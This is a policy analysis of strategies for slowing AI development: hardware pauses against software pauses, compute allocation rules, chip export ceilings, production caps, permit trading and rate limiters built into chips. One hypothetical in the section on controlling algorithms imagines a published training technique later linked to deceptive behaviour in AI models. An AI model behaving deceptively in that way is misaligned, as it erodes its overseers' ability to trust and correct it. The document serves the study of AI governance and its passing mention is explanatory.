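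A hardware pause creates a different overhang, because researchers may discover methods that they lack the chips to use. If the pause also stopped fab construction, developers would have to wait years for new fabs before they could use those methods at full scale.

### Davidson's dry tinder argument

Davidson applies the overhang objection to Plan A, which would stop software progress just before AI could set off a software intelligence explosion and would then fill the world with chips. Davidson compares this to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures of dry tinder to study and guide it. If the city loses control, the fire will burn much faster than it would have at the start.

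The AI Futures Project assumes that compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

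The fivefold estimate is plausible because it lies between the speedups in two cases. In Greenblatt's equation from the previous section, ten times as much compute for experiments makes research 2.8 times as fast. If AI systems do all the research, and the extra chips also let companies run ten times as many of them, research becomes ten times as fast.

The 600-fold figure is much harder to believe, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a company has. A laboratory that must wait a week for a result can't fit a year of research into a day. The 25-fold figure assumes that compute will grow faster than it does now. If compute only tripled each year, an explosion in 2033 would be about ten times as fast.

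The table applies the fivefold estimate to several policies, each lasting three years.

| Policy for three years | Stock of chips compared with the start | Speed of a software explosion compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 2030 to 2033 | about 100 times | about 25 times |
| Ban training while chips keep tripling | 27 times | about 10 times |
| Freeze production at last year's level | 3 times | about 2 times |
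| Halt production | the same | the same |

The last column shows only the effect of chips. Companies would keep improving their algorithms during a freeze or a halt, and this could bring an explosion closer or make it faster.

Unused algorithms would also accumulate under Plan A. Companies would have to publish any that the Consortium banned, so anyone who broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. Each government would have to worry that a rival might secretly reach superintelligence within a week, so it might decide to move first.

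How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to end in disaster anyway, speeding it up makes little difference. The argument against Plan A is strongest if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, because Plan A would supply the missing compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls such a shortage one of the strongest objections to the idea of a software explosion.

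The AI Futures Project accepts that the problem is real. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed making the build-up reversible. If the agreement collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with this. The plan's designers think there is about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040.

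### The case for letting hardware grow

The main argument for adding chips is that it may make AI systems easier to align with the goals people intend. A developer can make a model more capable by training a larger one with familiar methods or by changing how it works. A larger model may still reason in written text, which people can read and check, while a smaller, more efficient one might reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read. Davidson concedes that adding compute is probably safer and that this is a major drawback of a hardware pause, but says researchers will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually.

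More chips could also run more AI researchers. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. This would take an enormous amount of compute, and people would first have to build AI researchers they could trust.

Economic growth is also part of Plan A's appeal. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The plan aims to let people benefit from AI throughout the slowdown, partly out of doubt that an agreement offering only restraint would last.

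Hardware growth would also make covert projects less dangerous. If legitimate companies advance mainly by adding chips, a covert project with few chips falls further and further behind, whereas it can keep up with advances in software by stealing them.

In AI Futures Project's discussion, a commenter proposed dismantling the chip supply chain altogether, and one of Plan A's authors replied. The author argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value under Plan A, because everyone else would have so many more. In a world without new chips, the same project might improve its algorithms 10- or 100-fold over a decade and get to within a few years of automating AI research. The commenter answered that the hidden chips would probably wear out in about five years, and that spies would very likely discover the project.

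Davidson accepts that leaks are a serious drawback of relying on software and suggests ways to reduce them. Companies could improve their security, design their software around their own chips so that it runs badly on anyone else's, and favour algorithms that need large amounts of compute to work well. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a small project that stole such algorithms would gain less from them than a large company does.

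### Whether governments can control algorithms

Plan A depends on governments holding back algorithms for years. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the supply chain doubts that they can. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a training technique meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that it also makes models smarter, but the paper leaves out important details. By the time American regulators raise the matter with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. Later evidence links it to deceptive behaviour, but world leaders are busy with other disputes and slow to act. The commenter expects this kind of regulation to slow algorithmic progress no more than twofold, and is much more confident that governments can control chips, fabs and lithography machines, which are physical objects.

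Plan A suggests that compulsory publication could help, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for the research. But according to another commenter, a member of the group behind the plan has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not publication.

A hardware pause has a similar weakness, because existing chips may be enough for a software explosion. A reader commenting on Forethought's site objected that software progress is less predictable than hardware growth, because someone might find a way for AI to learn from far less data, and capabilities could then rise quickly on existing chips. Both strategies therefore need some control over AI research once AI can do much of it.

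Weaker controls could be enough if algorithmic progress depends heavily on growing compute, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes. The paper studies AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete at a given success rate. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper derives that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests.

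Taken literally, the model implies that progress would stop if compute stopped growing, which is a much stronger effect than those estimated in the previous section. But the model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it can't show that a hardware pause would prevent one.

### Why Davidson would start with a hardware pause

Davidson isn't sure which strategy is safer, but leans towards starting with a hardware pause because it keeps more options open. If governments hold back chips and later find that they can't align neuralese systems, they can build more data centres, although that will take time. If they build data centres first and later find that they can't detect violations quickly enough, they will have to destroy many of those data centres and the fabs that supply them, which people will be very reluctant to do. Meanwhile, governments will learn whether they can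 find covert projects and whether companies can keep their algorithms from leaking.

The argument that a pause keeps options open works well for chips but less well for software. A government can still build a data centre after a pause, but nobody can undo a discovery made during it. If a shortage of chips pushes companies towards efficient methods that people can't inspect, those methods will still exist when the shortage ends, and a covert project may have copied them. A hardware pause keeps more options open only if governments also steer research away from the most dangerous methods.

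Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. Plan A envisages China's share of the world's compute rising from 8% before the agreement to 20% in 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%. China would also get the published algorithms. If the agreement then broke down, China would be in a much better position to win the race. A halt to chip production would leave the existing shares roughly as they are. This would suit the United States but give China less reason to agree.

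### Limiting the compute that companies spend on research

An allocation rule can be set without deciding how many chips the world should have. AI Futures Project suggests that each company devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Kokotajlo has also suggested a simpler split of 80% for customers and 20% for research. If the customers' share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, because companies would have no compute left for training.

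Auditors with wide access to a company could check how much of its compute serves customers. METR has already had employee-like access at Anthropic. But a company could pay a customer to generate training data and send it back, or train on records of its customers' conversations. Under the proposal, companies would agree to do neither. Even if all of its compute had to serve customers, a company could stockpile training data beforehand and keep finding more efficient ways to run its models.

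Safety research is harder to check because much of it also improves capabilities. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish the code and results of work done with the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for the work alone and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies won't want to run safety experiments on their most advanced systems if they have to publish the code. The group suggests starting with a 5% safety share and some exemptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture, and raising the share once the rules work.

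These minimums would cut research sharply. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so limiting that share to 5% would cut it tenfold. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective cut would be fivefold. Greenblatt's equation implies that research would immediately slow to between 35% and 48% of its normal speed. Freezing chip production would take two to three years to slow research that much.

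The effect of a freeze would then keep growing, but the effect of an allocation rule would not. If a rule limited research to 5% of a company's compute, and its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the company would have as much research compute as before the rule within about two and a half years. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes avoiding this problem with a hard cap on the total compute that companies may use for research. A progressive tax would discourage companies from approaching the cap, and a limit on individual training runs would make the cap harder to evade.

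A fixed share also adds much of its extra time too early. The AI Futures Project would rather have more time later, when AI is more dangerous but can also help with safety research. One alternative is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress most when models are improving fastest. Another is to cap each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, at perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then move faster when they had good evidence of safety, but they would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share that applies equally to everyone would be much harder to abuse.

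### When an allocation rule is better than a chip limit

An allocation rule suits a government that has to act quickly and alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose one today with little preparation. It would not need any other government's consent, and American AI companies could keep serving customers and earning money.

It would also reduce research directly. Under a production cap, by contrast, companies might first cut their customers' computing power, as Anthropic did during the 2026 shortage, and research would slow last.

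A country acting alone can't keep this up for long, however. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn so much from American developers. After that, the United States would have to speed up again or persuade China to join.

The case for a chip limit is stronger in a long international agreement, because inspectors can count chips without learning what each one is doing. Enforcing an allocation rule would require the United States and China to agree on auditors and give them deep access to their leading companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also notes that AI's dependence on one supply chain gives governments significant leverage, though it warns that international restraint tends to concentrate power.

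An allocation rule also leaves a large reserve of chips that could be switched to research. A company limited to using 5% of its compute for research could increase that amount 20-fold overnight by cutting off its customers and ending its safety work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger for international agreements but considers it less important for a domestic rule, which would not last as long. Governments could combine the two limits, using an allocation rule to slow research at once and a production cap to slow the growth of the reserve.

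## Choosing what to cap and where to set the ceiling

A hardware limit must apply to something inspectors can measure. Besides chip performance and yearly production, governments could cap something that chipmakers or their customers depend on, such as memory, lithography machines or data centres. The choice determines which companies must comply, how soon the limit takes effect and how producers can get around it.

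| What governments cap | What inspectors measure | Who must comply | When it takes effect | How producers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | Speed, memory bandwidth or density of each model | Chip designers | When sales of faster chips stop | Sell more of the slower chips |
| Chips or total capacity made per year | Finished chips, or chips multiplied by their speed | Designers, fabs and packaging plants | Within months | Improve whatever the unit leaves out |
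| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Gigabytes shipped | Three large memory makers and their Chinese rivals | When stocks run out | Design chips that use other memory |
| Lithography machines and new fabs | Machines delivered, fabs under construction | ASML and the chipmakers | After two to four years | Switch existing fabs from phone chips to AI chips |
| Data centre construction | Power capacity in megawatts | Cloud companies and builders | When current projects finish | Replace old chips, or build abroad |

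### Limits on memory, machines and buildings

HBM looks like a good target for a cap because it has few suppliers and goes mostly into AI chips, though some AI chips work without it. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points to designs that rely on SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor itself, and notes that HBM figures are a very poor guide to how such chips perform. SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than HBM, so a large model has to be spread over many more processors. A cap on HBM would slow AI developers while they switched to SRAM, but it would also give chip designers a reason to switch.

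A limit on lithography machines would take longest to work, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. AI chips used about 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so existing fabs could make about eight times as many AI processors as they did that year by giving up phone and laptop chips, if packaging and memory kept up. AI's share has probably grown since, leaving less room to expand, but a limit on machines alone would still do little in its first few years.

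Data centres are easy to see, and inspectors can measure their power supply. But a moratorium on building them in one country, like the one proposed in a US bill, would send some construction abroad and still let owners put better chips in existing buildings. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of leading systems doubled each year while their performance grew 2.5-fold, so each megawatt supported about 1.25 times as much computing every year. If governments froze power capacity for three years and owners replaced all their chips, computing power would still roughly double.

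These limits would all be weaker if governments announced them long in advance. The chip export controls that the United States announced in October 2022 took effect within weeks, and companies complained that they had no time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A production cap has the same problem on a larger scale. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, six months' notice at the start of 2027 would let manufacturers add about 30 million H100-equivalents, more than half the existing stock.

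### How the United States set a ceiling on chip performance

Export controls are the best evidence of how a performance ceiling works, because they show how designers respond to a government limit on each chip.

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. One was a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which also covered chips that could be programmed to reach that speed, according to the law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). The other was a score of 4,800 for what the government now calls total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, performs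 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it barely met both thresholds.

Nvidia responded with the A800, whose connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Reuters, in a statement carried by The Express Tribune, that the chip met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, was the equivalent version of the H100. The A800 and H800 kept the computing speed of the originals, and their slower connections were a modest handicap.

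In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by dropping connection speed from the test. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported that the change ended sales of both chips to Chinese companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials probably also worried that Chinese companies could buy large numbers of weaker chips, each below 4,800, and train big models on those. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 would have caught such chips, but also old data centre chips and gaming cards that the government did not want to restrict.

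The solution was to add a measure of how advanced a chip is:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with modern transistor designs (typically the 16-nanometre generation or later) and excludes separate memory stacks. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing that by its 814 square millimetres of logic silicon gives a performance density of about 19.4.

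Under the 2023 rule, a data centre chip needs a full export licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Designers can no longer avoid the rule by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04. Putting several weak chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the rule either, because the government counts their combined performance. A lighter licensing procedure covers chips somewhat below these levels.

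Fabs have trouble applying these limits because they can't work out a chip's TPP or density from the design file a customer sends. CSET reports that the government therefore gave them a cruder test, which requires them to investigate further if a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and use HBM. A worldwide ceiling would need a similar test, since fabs would be the natural place to enforce it.

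Nvidia designed for the new thresholds too. Its H20 has a TPP of about 2,400 on the same 814 square millimetres of silicon, giving it a density of 2.9, just low enough to escape the 2023 thresholds. The H20 was a poor chip for training, but it was good for serving customers because its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a model.

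Since January 2026, the American ceiling for chip exports to China has included memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider exports case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials normally refuse chips that exceed either limit. The bandwidth figure counts ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, so designers can't avoid the limit by switching between them. The H200 is well under both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit. JD Supra reports that the government takes a 25% fee on these sales.

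An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab checks a sample from each batch for processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. It must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and it can't have a financial stake in the sale. The government can disqualify a lab at any time. A general performance ceiling could use the same kind of test, but China would be very unlikely to accept a system in which every lab was American.

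The 2026 rule also limits quantity. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what has already been shipped to customers in the United States, measured by total computing power. If American buyers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could get up to 500,000. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

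The chip performance level at which the United States normally refuses an export licence for China rose from 4,800 in 2022 to 21,000 in 2026. It grew about 1.6-fold a year, roughly as fast as leading chips were improving. To slow AI with a ceiling, governments would have to keep it fixed while the gap between the chips it permitted and the fastest that could be made grew every year.

### What it costs to buy more chips

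Even a fixed ceiling on chip speed leaves companies free to buy more chips. Suppose governments held chip speed at its present level for three years. At the recent growth rate of 1.6-fold a year, unrestricted chips would have become about four times as fast. A developer who wanted the computing power of 100,000 unrestricted chips would then need about 410,000 permitted ones.

The cost would rise much less than fourfold, because faster chips also cost more. Computing speed per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, so the larger cluster would cost about 1.3³, or 2.2, times as much. Computing speed per watt rises 1.25-fold a year, so the cluster would need about twice the power. If the unrestricted cluster cost $4 billion and drew 150 megawatts, the permitted one would cost nearly $9 billion and draw about 300 megawatts.

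That is expensive, but if leading companies kept nearly doubling their spending every year, their yearly purchases of computing power would still grow about sevenfold in three years, compared with about sixteenfold without the ceiling. If effective compute grows 18-fold a year, falling behind by a factor of 2.2 delays AI by only about three months. On the same assumptions, a three-year freeze on production would delay it by nine months.

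A ceiling that covers only speed might achieve little, because chipmakers can use newer manufacturing methods to make the permitted chip smaller, cheaper and more energy-efficient. They could also use the silicon for one fast chip to make four slower ones, getting the same total computing power from each wafer.

A ceiling on density would be harder to escape, because the total computing power of a year's chips equals their silicon area multiplied by their density. If every AI chip had to stay below 5.92, each wafer would yield less than a third as much computing power as one used for H200s. Buyers would need over three times as many wafers to compensate, and during a shortage they could get the extra wafers only by taking factory capacity from other products. But a strict density limit would waste silicon and electricity, and a production cap could achieve the same reduction without making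 every chip worse.

### Capping the year's production

Governments would also have to choose a unit for a production cap. If they cap the number of chips, designers can make each one faster. If chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year, the same number of chips would supply about four times as much computing power after three years. Designers could also put more silicon in each package and call it one chip.

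Counting total capacity solves this problem. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) measures capacity in H100-equivalents and argues that processing performance is most directly relevant to training but also a strong proxy for running models. The growth of AI agents has shown that this proxy can miss improvements in memory and connections. Regulators could set a separate limit on total memory bandwidth, as the United States now does for single chips. They would also need to choose the unit of arithmetic carefully, because a chip that doubles its speed by using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones keeps the same TPP, although it may do more useful work.

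The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, is the closest a government has come to a general quantity limit. It divided the world into close allies with almost no limits, countries such as China that were already barred, and a large middle group. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that each country in the middle group could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with the United States. Trusted cloud companies could exceed the limits under strict conditions.

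The rule also let any company in the middle group buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment warned that buyers could set up shell companies to use this exemption repeatedly. Thirty shell companies could buy 51,000 in a year, more than a country's three-year allocation. It suggested lowering the exemption to about 300. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned how well the limits would have held. Because the limits applied to imports, American companies could have bought the chips that other countries did not get.

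A production cap avoids that problem because it applies before anyone sells the chips. *Introducing Plan A* argues that the United States and China could control the supply fairly easily because so few companies are involved. The two governments would tell chip designers and fabs to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check.

### Plan A's cap and permits

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, includes a loose production cap. Participating countries would limit the growth of their compute and robot production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 100 times the computing power the whole world is expected to have at the end of 2026.

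A limit of fourfold growth would have had no effect in 2026, when chip production was growing more slowly. It starts to matter in the scenario because AI and robots are by then building factories far faster than people could. Companies want more AI and robots than the limit allows, and a permit for a single robot costs around $200,000. Governments that wanted to slow AI at its present pace would need a much lower limit.

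Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that governments would auction the permits and use the money to pay citizens a dividend. The auction would give the public some of the profit that scarcity would otherwise bring to chipmakers. But leading AI developers could still outbid hospitals, universities and smaller firms, unless governments reserved some permits for particular users. Rodriguez and Cox describe the permit system as holding growth to one doubling a year. They probably mean economic growth, since the limit on chips is fourfold.

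The countries would first have to divide the total among themselves. Dividing it by recent purchases would give the United States about 72% and China about 10%, while dividing it by population would give them about 4% and 17%. Neither government is likely to accept the formula that favours the other, so the countries would have to negotiate their shares.

### Trading the right to compute

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for a different purpose. They want to reduce AI's emissions and help smaller companies compete. Their system would cover only inference, because they fear that a general cap on computation would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. Each large company would receive free allowances according to a formula:

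allowances = computation performed × benchmark energy per operation × assistance factor

Regulators can use the assistance factor to reward or penalise a company, for example for its source of electricity. With a factor of one, a company that needs 20% less energy per operation than the benchmark could sell a fifth of its allowances, while one that needs more than the benchmark would have to buy some. Companies could also bank unused allowances for later years.

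Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that trading reduces computation. A company's losses from poor performance fall as it does more computation, in proportion to 1/x^k, where x is the amount of computation and k is a positive constant. Each operation costs a, and a permit for it costs b. The company then chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the operation itself, the company does about 71% as much computation as before. The number of allowances it receives isn't in the equation, because it affects how much the company pays or earns but not how much it computes. Only the permit price affects that, so a tax of the same size would work equally well. The model takes the price as given, so it can't be used to work out how tight a cap would have to be to produce that price.

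The proposal has serious weaknesses as a way to slow AI. The allowances grow with the amount of computation a company performs, so the total is not firmly fixed. The system also rewards efficiency, which lets developers do more with the same chips. It does not cover training, so a company short of inference permits could move its chips to training.

Bornstein and Bedi describe "grandfathering", in which each company receives a fixed fraction of its past total. This would be useful in a chip production cap because it would set a firm limit and be easy to calculate, but it would also protect Nvidia's dominance. Banking permits would be dangerous, because chipmakers could save them for years and then use them in a single burst of production.

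### Dismantling the supply chain

Under the strictest proposal, governments would shut the factories that make advanced AI chips, stop production of the lithography machines those factories need, and get rid of existing chips. Some advocates would also break up the engineering teams, because no single employee could reproduce TSMC's expertise alone. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners to hand in undeclared chips, perhaps at well above the market price.

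Advocates argue that chip limits would require less surveillance than the alternatives. Governments might have to keep track of former chip engineers, but would not have to watch everyone with a computer. Advocates also want to act soon because undetected chips become more dangerous as chips spread and algorithms improve, and officials may then turn to mass surveillance or even bomb data centres.

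Advocates expect consumers to lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. But closing all of TSMC's advanced lines would affect those products most, and advocates have not settled how many generations of chip technology the closures should cover. A narrower plan could close only the packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) factories that serve AI, although chipmakers could rebuild packaging lines more easily than whole fabs.

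Dismantling is also a poor fit for a temporary limit, because reassembling a scattered workforce might take even longer than building new fabs. Governments would still have to collect the existing chips or wait for them to wear out. The proposal makes most sense to people who want to delay advanced AI for decades.

### Where AI chips end and consumer chips begin

All but the broadest of these limits need a definition of an AI chip, and speed alone isn't enough to distinguish AI chips from others. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is higher than that of the A100, an AI chip. The A100 differs mainly in having more memory and much faster connections to other chips.

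The 2023 export rule therefore treats chips differently depending on whether a company designed or marketed them for data centres. CSET explains that officials look for features such as high-speed connection sockets and read the company's advertising. Chips for other uses face restrictions only if their TPP is at least 4,800, and those restrictions are lighter. An RTX 4090 going to China needs an expedited licence, while one going to a Chinese company's branch in Vietnam needs none. Nvidia soon produced a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

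Companies could exploit this boundary by training AI on consumer cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimated that data centre chips were about three times as fast as consumer ones for training large models in 2025, and that this would rise to about five times by 2035. A company with a large stockpile of consumer cards could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but would not keep up with the frontier. Under a strict production cap, though, companies might accept chips that are a third as fast. Nvidia also sells desktop cards for AI that are within about a factor of three of its data centre chips on most measures, and a cap would probably have to include those.

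Phones and ordinary computers are much less useful for training frontier models. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread over scattered locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do secretly.

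The danger would grow if people owned more devices. With twice as many, the share needed would fall to 2.5–5%, and better algorithms would lower it further. On current trends, consumer hardware production would reach twice its present level, which is Plan A's trigger, in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. If governments then used both of Plan A's remedies, manufacturers would need permits only for chips that could still train AI. Buyers would not need a licence for a laptop, but they would pay more for one with an unmodified chip. The plan depends on engineers finding a way to block AI training without impairing games, graphics and the AI features people run on their own devices.

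## Building a rate limiter into chips

A chip with a rate limiter leaves the factory able to run at full speed, unlike a laptop chip altered so that it can't train AI. Governments could tighten or relax the limit even after the chip is installed in a data centre.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A limiter avoids this problem if the chip stops by default and needs regular permission to continue.

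### Four ways to slow a chip

The most flexible design is a licence that expires. It uses digital signatures, which depend on matching pairs of numbers called keys. A licensing body signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. A renewal could work like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores the licensing body's public key in the chip, along with a secret key that identifies that particular chip.
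2. Before the licence runs out, the chip produces a signed request that contains a random number.
3. If the licensing body agrees to renew, it signs a licence that repeats the random number and states how long the chip may run.
4. A secure processor, a small separate computer built into the chip or attached to it, checks the signature and the number, then resets a counter.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the secure processor slows or stops the main chip.

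The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Since the messages are short, an operator could carry them in and out of a data centre that has no internet connection. The system also needs a tamper-resistant casing. Without one, the owner might replace the stored key, reset the counter or cut the link between the secure processor and the main chip.

Metering works the same way, except that the licence grants a number of operations instead of a length of time. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed could perform about 6 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a weekly licence for 3 × 10^20 would hold it to half its capacity. The owner could still use the chip at full speed from Monday to midday on Thursday, which would suit a company with a short, urgent experiment. Regulators would have to decide whether unused operations carry over. If they do, a company could save them for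 one very large training run. Regulators would also have to decide how to count 4-bit and 8-bit operations, as they would for a production cap.

A limit on clock speed is simpler. A processor works in time with an internal clock, which can tick almost two billion times a second in an H100. Halving the clock speed roughly halves the rate of calculation. The effect is smaller when running a finished model, because that often depends mainly on memory speed. A clock limit would therefore slow training more than the services customers use, which is probably an advantage for governments that want to restrain research. But a slower chip uses less power, so a company with a fixed electricity supply could make up some of the loss by running more chips.

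The fourth design limits connections between chips. Each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small group of chips that the manufacturer fixed in advance, and any link outside the group would be slow. Chips in a group would use each other's keys to verify membership. A group of 72, the number in one of Nvidia's large server racks, could run a big model for customers but would be far too slow for frontier training. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 72 H100s about 110 years.

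Companies could try to combine many groups of chips over the slow links, and better methods of spreading out training would weaken the limit. The limit would also do little to stop small experiments like those behind many of the innovations Barnett studied.

| Design | Parts needed besides a secure processor and casing | What exists in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Stored keys, a counter or clock | Signature checks on the software that starts the chip | Someone must control the renewals |
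| Metered operations | A trusted counter of operations | Counters that engineers use to measure performance | Operations differ in value |
| Clock speed limit | A clock control that the owner can't change | Clock controls that owners set themselves | Less effect on memory-bound work |
| Connection limit | Keys for every chip in a group, control of the links | Encryption on some links between chips | Training can spread over slow links |

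Designers can combine these mechanisms. For example, an expiring licence could state a maximum clock speed, so that a chip drops to 10% of its normal speed when the licence runs out instead of stopping.

### From export proposals to flexible guarantees

The early studies had a narrower aim than slowing AI worldwide. In early 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed renewable licences and fixed groups of chips to make exports safer. If an exported chip couldn't join a supercomputer, or would stop working without a new licence, the United States might be able to sell it to more countries. Around the same time, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that commercial chips already contained many of the necessary parts, but that these needed strengthening to withstand a determined government.

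The most detailed designs since then are in a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called flexHEG, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) worked out the engineering. In flexHEG, a "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure monitors how the chip is used and applies rules. Because the processor can run any program, the same hardware could enforce a licence, a cap on the number of operations or a limit on connections, and governments could change the rule later.

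In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block it. The limiter then works even if the main chip's reports are false. Petrie and Aarne suggest building this into the network interface controller, the part that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Other companies might be able to make that part without help from Nvidia.

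They compare four ways to add such a system:

- **Built-in hardware** gives the best security, but it needs the chip designer's cooperation and probably years of preparation. Manufacturers can't add it to existing chips.
- **Retrofitted hardware** is quicker and works on existing chips, but an attacker can separate it from the chip more easily.
- **Firmware**, the basic code that controls a device's parts, could turn existing chips into licensed ones through an update. Many devices already refuse firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and some also refuse to go back to an older version. But someone with physical access can sometimes defeat these checks.
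- **Software** on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips is quickest of all, and the easiest for an owner to replace.

The secure enclosure matters more for a limiter than for an inspection system. Inspectors may only need a casing that shows signs of tampering, since a country that wants to cheat secretly will fear discovery. Such a casing won't restrain a government that has openly left an agreement and wants to run its chips at full speed. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone can bypass the controls.

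Such an enclosure would make false alarms expensive. If it wrongly disabled one chip in a thousand each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them. Ordinary repairs would also be harder, because a technician opening a server could look much like an attacker.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% for the system in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the idea. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These figures are for what buyers would tolerate, which may differ from what a finished product would cost. Plan A's hardware for checking compliance is expected to add less, perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

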